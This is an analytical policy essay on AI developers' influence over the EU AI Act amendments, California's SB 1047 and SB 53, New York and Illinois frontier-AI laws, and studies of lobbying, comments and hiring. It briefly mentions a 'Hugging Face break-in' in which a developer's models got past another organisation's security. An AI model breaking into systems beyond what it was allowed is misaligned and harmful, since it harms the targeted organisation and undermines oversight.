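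In January 2026, before the Council and Parliament took their positions, the EU's data protection authorities published a joint opinion that recommended keeping the stricter rules on sensitive data and registration. The legislators then moved away from the Commission's proposal on both, and the authorities largely got what they had asked for. This is stronger evidence of influence than any the campaigners offer against the companies over the Omnibus. It isn't conclusive, because both institutions had negotiated the original Act and might have defended it anyway.

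Meta's access to politicians doesn't explain the result either. The campaigners counted 38 meetings between the company and far-right members of the current Parliament, up from one in the previous term. But the Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, a majority far-right members could not have produced alone.

The final amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, with both fixed dates and the ban on sexual images, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Grok, a frontier developer's product, helped prompt the ban, although the package was meant to lighten the rules. The ban followed months of concern about such images, including a Commission investigation in January into Grok's role in spreading them on X.

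## Bargaining over American state and federal legislation

In California, outsiders can often read both the drafts of a bill and the companies' requests, whereas they could read each draft of the European code but few of the requests. Companies send legislators signed and dated letters, committees publish analyses of amended bills, and sponsors explain their changes at recorded hearings. SB 1047 (2024) and SB 53 (2025) are therefore good cases for comparing what developers asked for with what they got. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 show what happened when other states took up the same ideas.

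### Anthropic's changes to SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was the most demanding of these bills. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol before training such a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and undergo outside audits. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The state could also have sued for large penalties before anyone was harmed.

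In a letter of July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill but would if the committee made every change on a long list. The company wanted California to hold developers responsible for actual catastrophes instead of judging their precautions in advance, because it said nobody yet knew which precautions worked. As an example, it cited its own safety policy, which its leaders had spent months drafting and in which they still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

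Wiener amended the bill on August 15. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained the changes on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors. Some of Anthropic's requests failed that summer but came true in SB 53 a year later:

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after August 15 | SB 53 as passed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but another agency took over its main powers | No such office |
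| Before any harm, punish only missing or false safety protocols and imminent danger | Fines only for harm or imminent risk, but the attorney general could still seek court orders | Fines for breaking the law's rules, which mostly concern disclosure |
| Count the quality of a developer's protocol when deciding whether it took "reasonable care" | Adopted | No new liability for harm |
| Drop identity checks on large customers of cloud companies | Kept | None |
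| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Kept, with lighter duties | Contractors removed |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |

SB 1047 provides better evidence of influence than the 30-day review window or the European discrimination clause. Anthropic made its requests in writing three weeks before the amendments, which moved the bill towards many of them. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), Wiener said the amendments took the company's concerns into account. Other critics can claim some of the credit. Calvin wrote, for example, that startups and larger companies had objected to a rule on uniform prices, which Anthropic also wanted removed. But Anthropic's letter had spelled out the specific legal mechanism in the reasonable care clause, so the company very probably influenced at least that clause.

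Some of the advice would have been hard for anyone but a developer to give. Anthropic pointed out that a company can't describe every test in detail before a training run that lasts for months. The amended bill required those details before release instead of before training.

On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the version Anthropic had suggested and the original. Anthropic thought the bill's benefits now "likely" outweighed its costs, but was not certain.

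### The opposition and the veto

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because dangers such as biological weapons are matters of national security. It also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". He was nearly right. OpenAI objected to the provisions that put state agencies in charge of enforcement, but it would presumably have objected to any state enforcing such rules, so Wiener could not have satisfied it by redrafting the bill.

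The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote on August 2 that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Wiener's concessions won qualified approval from one developer, but in a letter after the amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged his efforts and still saw "substantial problems".

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15. Senator Scott Wiener said in his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* that the bill would write into law what the largest companies had already promised voluntarily. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

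Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that he disagreed with those who saw no role for California in the technology's national-security implications. OpenAI got the veto it wanted, but Newsom's stated reasons do not show that its letter persuaded him.

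Governor Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024 may not be the whole explanation. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to models above a very high threshold of computing power and reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If his chief worry had been the neglect of smaller models, SB 53 should have troubled him too. He opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so the economic argument may have counted for more than he said.

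### The expert working group

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a group that would recommend a better approach. Li had lobbied against SB 1047, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. MultiState was therefore surprised by how closely the principles in the group's draft report matched the bill Newsom had vetoed.

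The group published the draft in March 2025 with an online form for comments. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the report, received more than 60 submissions. Academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them, so industry sent at most half. This was more balanced than the European provider workshops because everyone used the same form. But the writers summarised the comments without naming who sent them, so outsiders can't match a change in the report to a company's request unless the company published its own submission.

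The group said it had strengthened its warning against using computing power as the only threshold, and had added a note that the First Amendment might limit compulsory disclosure. It also put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition of the incidents companies must report, so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones. Some commenters thought it unfair to draw lessons from tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, because AI developers had been more cooperative. The group kept its own view on many of these criticisms.

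Before the report came out, SB 53 dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. By July 2025, Wiener had added several of the group's ideas. Developers would have to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and members of the public could submit reports too, a combination that Bommasani and colleagues had recommended. The bill did not include legal protection for outside researchers who test models, which the group had also favoured.

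### How SB 53 shrank

An Assembly committee made the bill stricter in July, and Wiener cut it back in early September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) published an analysis of the July version. In a second analysis, prepared for a hearing on September 11, the same committee (2025) listed the cuts and wrote that Wiener made them "to address opposition concerns".

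| Subject | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Risks from models used inside a company | Published assessments | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Outside testing before release | Developers disclose how much access testers had and any limits on what they may tell the public or officials | Developers summarise how far outside evaluators were involved |
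| Loss of control that a developer must report | If it causes death, injury or damage to money or property | If it causes death or injury |
| Size of a "catastrophic risk" | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage |

Only the change in the last row made the law broader. The narrower rule on loss of control may have mattered within a year. California's officials did not treat the Hugging Face break-in as reportable. Under the earlier wording, a regulator could have argued that it was a loss of control that had damaged another company's property. OpenAI might have disputed both the loss of control and the damage, but the state would have had a much stronger case.

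It is harder to say which opponents won these cuts. At the September hearing, which CalMatters (2025) transcribed, Wiener said he had worked "with stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, a youth advocacy group that sponsored the bill, also mentioned negotiations with the governor's staff. The governor had already vetoed one bill, so he did not need to write a letter to get changes to the next. Billen added that the final text was closer to the working group's recommendations. That is hard to accept for audits, which the committee had added in July to follow the group's advice.

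The positions on record in September were as follows:

- **In support:** Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, which sponsored the bill, along with labour and civil society groups and Anthropic.
- **Opposed:** the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress.
- **Opposed unless amended:** the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association.

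Anthropic was the only frontier developer the committee named as a supporter or opponent. The committee's vice-chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the large platforms had taken no position, and Wiener said he couldn't speak for them. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had supported SB 53. Either it began supporting the bill after the hearing or it had not put its position on the public record.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it relied on disclosure and avoided what Anthropic called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. But the law lacks a stronger incentive, such as liability for catastrophes, which Anthropic had called essential. In its August 2024 letter to Newsom, the company had argued that disclosure alone would let companies publish very weak safety plans and risk little more than public disapproval. Wiener described SB 53 as "a transparency Bill, not a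 liability Bill", according to a CalMatters transcript of another hearing.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act with a requirement for independent audits, but the requirement was later dropped. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says this happened quietly, after months of negotiations "featuring heavy industry influence". It names no company and cites no letter, so the claim does not meet the first condition of the test of influence.

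A good rival explanation is that officials wanted New York's RAISE Act to match California's law. California had dropped its own audits in September 2025, a few months before New York's governor signed the act, and the two laws' definitions of catastrophic risk match. The laws still differ in places, as New York has a shorter reporting deadline and no whistleblower rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

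Reports disagree about whether New York's law kept any audit requirement. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) describes a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to fall under the law. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that compared the three states' statutes, found no audit requirement in New York or California, and is probably the more reliable source.

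Illinois brought back audits with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The law requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill throughout its passage. Anthropic also sent representatives to the signing. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association also opposed the bill.

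The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said he had discussed the problem with legal staff and that a working group of lawmakers had researched whether anyone could carry out the audits. The group found small specialist firms and large accounting firms that could, so he kept the requirement. The House passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate passed it 52 to 5.

Lawmakers still made concessions, delaying the main duties until 2028 and clarifying who could be an auditor, what an audit should cover and how auditors must protect company secrets. CBS News reported that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and the nonprofit Secure AI, but did not say which group had requested which changes. Anthropic may have influenced the audit rules, but lawmakers kept them.

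The audits also check only whether a company has followed its own published safety framework. They do not judge whether the framework is good enough or how dangerous the model is, so a company could pass every year by promising very little. The NYU center noted that some developers write commitments too vague to audit, such as a statement that they "may" seek advice from outside experts.

### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

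WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reported that Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee in April 2026 that the company was open to a coordinated, state-led approach. Less than two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 largely because it was a state law. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called the new strategy "reverse federalism". States would pass matching laws until these amounted to a national standard, which Congress could later adopt. Illinois lawmakers estimated that their state, California and New York already made up about 40% of the American AI market.

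OpenAI and the states had both changed their positions. The company now supported annual audits, which it could have left off its list and which the California trade associations had opposed. The states had stopped trying to impose anything like the duty of reasonable care in SB 1047.

The strategy could make it harder to pass stronger laws later. Lehane named three core elements for every state: safety frameworks with public risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He acknowledged that legislators often add other provisions to win votes, but warned that these could lead to "policy creep" and a confusing patchwork. He also thought states should leave highly technical reviews and major national-security risks to federal experts. His list did not include liability for harm or any power to stop a release. A legislator who proposed either would now face the objection that her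 state was departing from the common approach, as well as any objections to the proposal itself.

Two months later Lehane was more flexible. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that matching laws did not mean "freezing requirements in place", and endorsed four more California bills. The bills covered independent safety assessors, standards for AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and screening by companies that make synthetic DNA. He said OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them but changed its mind because of the recent jump in what models can do. All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsements came too late to affect the wording, though they might have encouraged Newsom to sign.

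### What developers want from Congress

By September 2026 OpenAI was asking Congress to pass mandatory federal rules before adjourning. The rules would apply to the few companies that build the most capable systems. CAISI would lead testing of their models, and the companies would have to undergo independent audits, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and meet strong security standards. OpenAI also wanted shared ways to measure progress towards AI that improves itself.

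After the Hugging Face break-in, it added that a developer whose models get past an organisation's security and reach confidential information should promptly notify that organisation. Lehane wrote that the company was still working out which other incidents a federal law should cover.

The proposals do not settle whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. Lehane wrote of "a single national frontier safety regime", but also said that federal and state efforts should reinforce each other. A state like Illinois might lose its audits if Congress passed a weaker law and barred states from going further.

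Anthropic has also said it would prefer federal rules, but it has consistently opposed making states wait for them. It told Newsom in 2024 that Congress was unlikely to act in time. In the same letter, it predicted that more prescriptive rules could make sense in as little as two or three years, once the industry knew which practices worked. By June 2026 it wanted governments to have the legal power to block unsafe releases, which none of the three state laws provides. This change roughly matched the timing it had predicted, but its dispute with the Commerce Department that month also gave it a reason to prefer written rules.

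Other developers have offered less detail. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it was joining "other AI labs" in opposing SB 1047. In July 2026 Lehane praised a new paper by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as a contribution to the debate on international standards.

Congress has produced proposals but no law, so a developer that asks for federal rules instead of state ones may get neither. In its letter opposing SB 1047, OpenAI endorsed a bill to give the federal testing institute the backing of Congress, but almost two years later the institute still had no permanent legal standing. Lehane, however, singled out a recent proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan as a productive step.

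### Workable laws or weak ones

On one reading, developers helped legislators write laws that companies could follow and governors would sign. Anthropic corrected mistakes in SB 1047. SB 53 gave California a disclosure law after a more ambitious bill had failed, and Illinois built on it by adding audits, with the support of two leading developers. Those developers did not get everything they wanted. Anthropic supported the Illinois law even though it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, a deadline that Anthropic had told California was more likely to distract people than to help them.

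Critics can answer that the industry kept the laws from requiring much. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The later laws mainly require them to describe their precautions and, in Illinois, to prove that they took them, but no state checks whether the precautions are adequate.

The need for workable rules can't fully explain that retreat. In August 2024 Anthropic, which the bill would have covered, judged that the amended SB 1047 "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". That version still contained the duty of care, the audits and the link between a company's safety protocol and its liability, and it was much stronger than the law that replaced it.

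But this does not show that developers caused the retreat. The best-documented cause is Newsom's veto, and his staff took part in the talks that produced the final SB 53. OpenAI and much of the industry pushed for the veto, and the trade associations pushed for a narrower SB 53. Whether Newsom would have acted the same way without them is unclear, because the relevant conversations left no public record. The audits are a clearer case of developer influence, because California removed them after opposition and Illinois kept them despite opposition from many of the same trade associations. The most visible difference in Illinois was that OpenAI and Anthropic both openly supported the bill.

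## Comments, lobbying and hiring: what studies of influence measure

The history of one bill can show whether a company got a clause changed, but not how often companies influence policy. To measure that across many policies, researchers have mostly counted written comments to agencies, lobbying money, people who change jobs and news stories, all of which leave public records. Phone calls usually leave no public record, and the cancellation of the signing in May 2026 depended on one.

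### Who gives agencies evidence

An American agency that wants to make a binding rule generally has to publish a draft, invite written comments from anyone and consider them before issuing the final version. Agencies also publish requests for information, often before they have drafted anything. Most agencies post the comments online in a file called a docket. A developer might use its comment to warn that a proposed test would expose trade secrets, or to describe its own experiments.

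In theory, public comments are a good route to information capture, because companies could fill the docket with technical material that officials cannot check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* by measuring what evidence different groups give federal agencies about AI.

The researchers began with 208 search results from the Federal Register, the government's official journal. They kept 40 dockets, from 10 agencies, that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. These dockets held 13,698 comments. They then removed comments shorter than two pages, near-identical ones from mass campaigns and files with little readable text, which left 2,664. About 80% of the short comments came from individuals, so the study covers organisations much better than the general public.

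The researchers used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find each sentence that cited a source and match it to its link, footnote or reference. They checked the model against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. The model found about 90% of the citing sentences they had marked, and about 82% of the sentences it returned were correct.

They then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, using simple rules and academic databases for most of them. For the remaining 2,714 citations, Claude Opus 5 searched the web and suggested a category. The researchers accepted its answer only when it reported high confidence, which it did for half of them, and coded the rest themselves. When they checked 623 of the accepted answers, 620 were right.

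Long comments cite more than short ones, so the team compared comments of equal length. It also adjusted for organisations that comment repeatedly and for dockets that attract more citations. A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. The table shows how many citations other groups supplied for each citation from a business.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources |
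|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| University | 2.4 | About 8 | No clear difference |
| Civil society group | 2.3 | About 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | No clear difference |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | No clear difference | 3.3 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Businesses mainly cited websites, and cited research articles 83% less often. Companies trying to overwhelm agencies with technical literature would probably cite more research, and Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. They also found no reliable difference between businesses and other groups in how often they cited their own work, although they had expected businesses to do so more, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of self-citations, including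 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and nine universities.

The result is less reassuring than it looks, because counting citations misses evidence that appears only in the comment itself. Suppose a developer tells an agency that a proposed safeguard stopped only 2% of attacks in the developer's own unpublished tests. Nobody else can supply or check that figure, which is how information capture would work, but the study would count no citation. A company with a low count could therefore have little evidence, or evidence that only it holds.

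The business category also covers every kind of company that commented, so its averages are weak evidence about frontier developers. Many companies are also represented by trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms submit informal material and leave the legal case to their associations. If so, a company's own comment could look thin even though its association had submitted a thorough one.

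The study also covers only what agencies received. Many of the dockets have not led to a regulation, so the researchers had no outcomes to test influence against.

### What agencies do with comments

Studies of rulemaking outside AI have looked at outcomes. According to Tran and colleagues, early studies found little evidence that taking part in rulemaking gave industry disproportionate influence. But *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments and found that agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction others wanted. Susan Webb Yackee's work with other colleagues also shows that agencies respond to the number and content of comments.

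Comparing a rule before and after the comments arrived gives better evidence of influence than counting citations. But if a company had already persuaded officials before they wrote the draft, it would have little left to ask for in its comments, and the comparison would miss that earlier influence.

In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Agencies often cite particular comments when they explain a final rule. About two-thirds of those citations came with no change to the binding text, and agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy.

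Counting how often officials mention a company can therefore overstate its influence, since an agency could discuss OpenAI's objections at length and reject all of them. Love's finding doesn't refute the Yackees', though, because the changes that accompanied a third of citations could still have favoured business.

*When Will They Listen?*, from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, looked at rules with large economic effects. Agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They granted more than half of the requests for clearer language, but a significantly smaller share of the requests for changes of substance. Agencies wrote their most detailed replies to comments on a rule's legal foundation, but rarely changed policy because of those comments.

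Counting requests about wording together with requests about substance can make a fair agency look biased. Suppose an agency grants 60% of requests for clearer wording and 30% of requests to change the substance, whoever makes them. Businesses make 100 requests, 80 of them about wording, and the agency grants 54. Civil society groups also make 100, but only 20 are about wording, so the agency grants 36. A researcher who counted only successes would think the agency favoured business, although it treated both groups the same.

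The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a rule matching a group's wishes does not by itself establish capture. A company may have asked only for what it expected to get, or a frightening incident may have led both the company and the regulator to want the same rule. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, a regulator might tighten security rules at the same time as OpenAI publicly asked for tighter ones. The four-part test of influence therefore requires more than agreement.

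### Lobbying money

Lobbying reports are easier to find than comments but much harder to interpret. Companies that lobby the US federal government must report every quarter how much they spent, which subjects they lobbied on and which parts of the government they contacted. For July to September 2026, Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use, reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each figure was a record high for the company. Nvidia used a different accounting method from the other two, so its total is not exactly comparable with theirs.

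Both companies' lobbying spending has grown fast. In the same quarter of 2023, the year it first registered to lobby, Anthropic spent at least $50,000, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the first half of 2026, it spent $3.53 million, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to a Financial Times article carried by Golem. Including the third quarter, Anthropic has spent $5.64 million so far in 2026 and OpenAI has spent $3.75 million.

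Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Meta spent $7.1 million and Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $4.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the large technology companies. Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists that quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimated that lobbyists in Washington earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025.

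European totals are rougher, since organisations on the EU's transparency register give their annual spending as a range. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl counted €151 million a year, but that covers the whole technology industry, so it isn't directly comparable with the American filings of two or three developers. The EU also publishes records of many senior officials' meetings. In 2023, 77% of high-level European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with industry, according to a campaigners' count cited by Wei and colleagues. Meeting records measure access better than spending does, though they don't show what anyone asked for.

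American lobbying filings have a similar gap. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that listing a provision does not show whether a company supported or opposed it, and that spending does not show whether the company got the outcome it wanted. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, OpenAI lobbied on copyright, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Anthropic listed AI provisions in a children's online safety bill, export controls, the electricity costs of data centres, and Trump's order renaming AI "superintelligence".

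The companies' combined lobbying spending should therefore not be counted as spending against regulation. Anthropic was one of the biggest spenders among the AI specialists, and it had supported both SB 53 and the Illinois audit law. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, nonetheless told Infobae that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation and no accountability. Some of the other spending had little to do with safety, such as Nvidia's lobbying on 6G networks and quantum computing. According to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the lobbying was as much about winning government support for the industry as about deterring regulation.

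Companies also tend to spend more on lobbying when governments threaten them. Anthropic's record quarter began just after the Commerce Department restricted its models, and OpenAI's included the Hugging Face break-in. A researcher who compared spending with policy might find that the most restricted companies lobbied the most, and could wrongly conclude that lobbying was useless or even harmful to them.

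### Campaign money

The sums in election campaigns are much larger. Most of the known money goes through super PACs, US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. In a tally published after the first quarter, Tech Oversight put the technology industry's contributions to super PACs for the 2026 midterms at more than $190 million. That is more than 30 times what Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on lobbying in their record quarter.

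The best-funded group on the industry's side is Leading the Future, which generally opposes AI regulation. It had raised over $100 million by November 2025 (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Its donors included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. An affiliate, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal law that would override state laws. Meta set up two super PACs of its own and pledged "tens of millions" of dollars to one of them, the American Technology Excellence Project, to support state candidates friendly to AI.

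In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards on AI. The donation was several times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year, but only a fraction of what the opposing group, Leading the Future, had raised.

Executives' donations do not always match their company's stated policy. Brockman gave money to a group that fights state AI laws, while OpenAI backed the Illinois audit law and encouraged other states to pass matching ones. Executives can donate as individuals and may disagree with each other, but a legislator who wanted to know OpenAI's real position could reasonably have been confused.

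In November 2025, Leading the Future launched a multimillion-dollar campaign against its first target, Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. The bill was then waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's signature and, according to Lau and colleagues, would have banned the release of "high-risk models". Hochul signed the act, but the law has no such ban.

That sequence suggests that the campaign changed the law but doesn't prove it. A wish to match California's law, which also contains no ban, could also explain the change. If the campaign did have an effect, it may have been on legislators elsewhere who saw what happened to Bores and decided not to sponsor a similar bill, and nobody can count the bills they never wrote. Election results wouldn't show whether the campaign had an effect either, because a super PAC can improve its record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway.

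### Moving between companies and government

Governments need officials who understand frontier models, and many of the people who do have worked for a developer. Critics call the movement of such people between governments and developers a revolving door. Officials might treat a former employer, or one they hope to join, leniently, and former officials can sell access to their contacts.

Wei and colleagues collected several examples from the early debates. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the French developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. In Washington, a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. When Schumer held his first AI Insight Forum in 2023, Microsoft was the only company with two representatives there. The American example shows at most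 an extra seat at a meeting, not lobbying for a specific provision as in the French case.

Companies can also fund jobs in government. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described such jobs for technical staff in Congress, which has few technical staff of its own. One interviewee thought this expertise sometimes made offices less likely to propose the most extreme forms of regulation. That could be because the staff favoured the companies, or because they spotted proposals that would not have worked.

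The link between a company and a policy can run through several people and organisations, as a dispute about the Biden administration shows. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Jason Matheny, a senior White House adviser in 2021 and 2022, had used a little-known law to hire staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and some critics called this a conflict of interest. A shared worry about dangerous AI could also explain why people work for such nonprofits, support such policies and invest in a company that promises to be careful. Matheny left the White House to run RAND, the research organisation where Wei and colleagues did their study of capture.

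Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as head of CAISI on a Monday in April 2026. People who spoke anonymously to The Washington Post said the White House forced him out that Thursday, and that officials were concerned that he had worked for Anthropic, which was then fighting the administration. The Post's story appears in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026).

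The Commerce Department gave a different account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department had selected Chris Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process. A department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in another direction. Both accounts can be true, since the department could have picked Fall because the White House objected to Burns. The department gave no reason for the change, and the Post's explanation fits the timing.

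NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that Fall ran the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, so he knew government science well. But CAISI lost a director with inside experience of two of the companies it tests.

An industry background did not in itself disqualify someone. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, had both advised the White House on AI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Sacks had moved to a presidential advisory council and that Krishnan was about to leave. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was carrying on their work, including a push for federal law to override state AI laws. Their influence on policy had outlasted their jobs, while Burns had almost no time to influence policy.

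A simple count of job moves would miss Burns's removal. It would record him as a developer's researcher who took over the government's testing centre, and someone might read that as a gain for Anthropic. It is also unclear whether his removal protected the public. It avoided a possible conflict of interest, but other researchers may have concluded that a few years at an unpopular company could lose them a government job.

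### What experts thought in 2024

Interviews can cover events that never appear in official records. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. They showed each expert a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The table gives the six most common answers, with examples from the interviews.

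| Channel | Interviews, of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would lose an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding research that suits the company |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Impressing politicians who want to be close to a "cool tech CEO" |
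| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Experts identified donations and gifts as important in four interviews and discussed information overload in one. They disagreed about the revolving door. Some thought it was not yet a serious problem, while others expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret.

Most respondents did not think that companies had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about the industry's influence. Most feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those thought it made no sense to talk of barriers to entry when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

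These numbers show what well-informed people believed, which is useful because so much happens in private. They do not measure how strong each channel was. 15 experts could all name agenda-setting because it was powerful, or because it was a familiar idea and on the list they were given. The sample was not random, and the researchers contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. An expert outside the companies might not know about a successful private request, and a lobbyist might exaggerate what a request achieved to impress clients.

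The experts' verdict on capture also dates from early 2024, when nobody was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the EU, and super PAC spending on AI was still mostly a threat. The interviews are a good record of opinion before SB 1047, the European code and the 2026 executive order, but they can't show whether any of those resulted from capture.

### Counting capture in the news

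In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms that can lead to regulatory capture, in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles, market power, getting round existing law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They then read 100 news articles and recorded 249 instances of these mechanisms.

The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from stories that experts had collected in a private forum, all of which were already about regulation and the influence on it. For the rest, they searched for stories around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, narrowed the 24,629 results to 181 relevant Reuters articles, and took a sample of 75.

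The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The lower figures do not show that lobbying was rare, because Reuters covers a summit's announcements more readily than the meetings that preceded them. A journalist also has to find out about a private meeting before a researcher can count it.

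Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped the labels they could not agree on. Some disagreements came from missed evidence, but others were about what the categories meant, so another pair of readers might well have reached a total other than 249.

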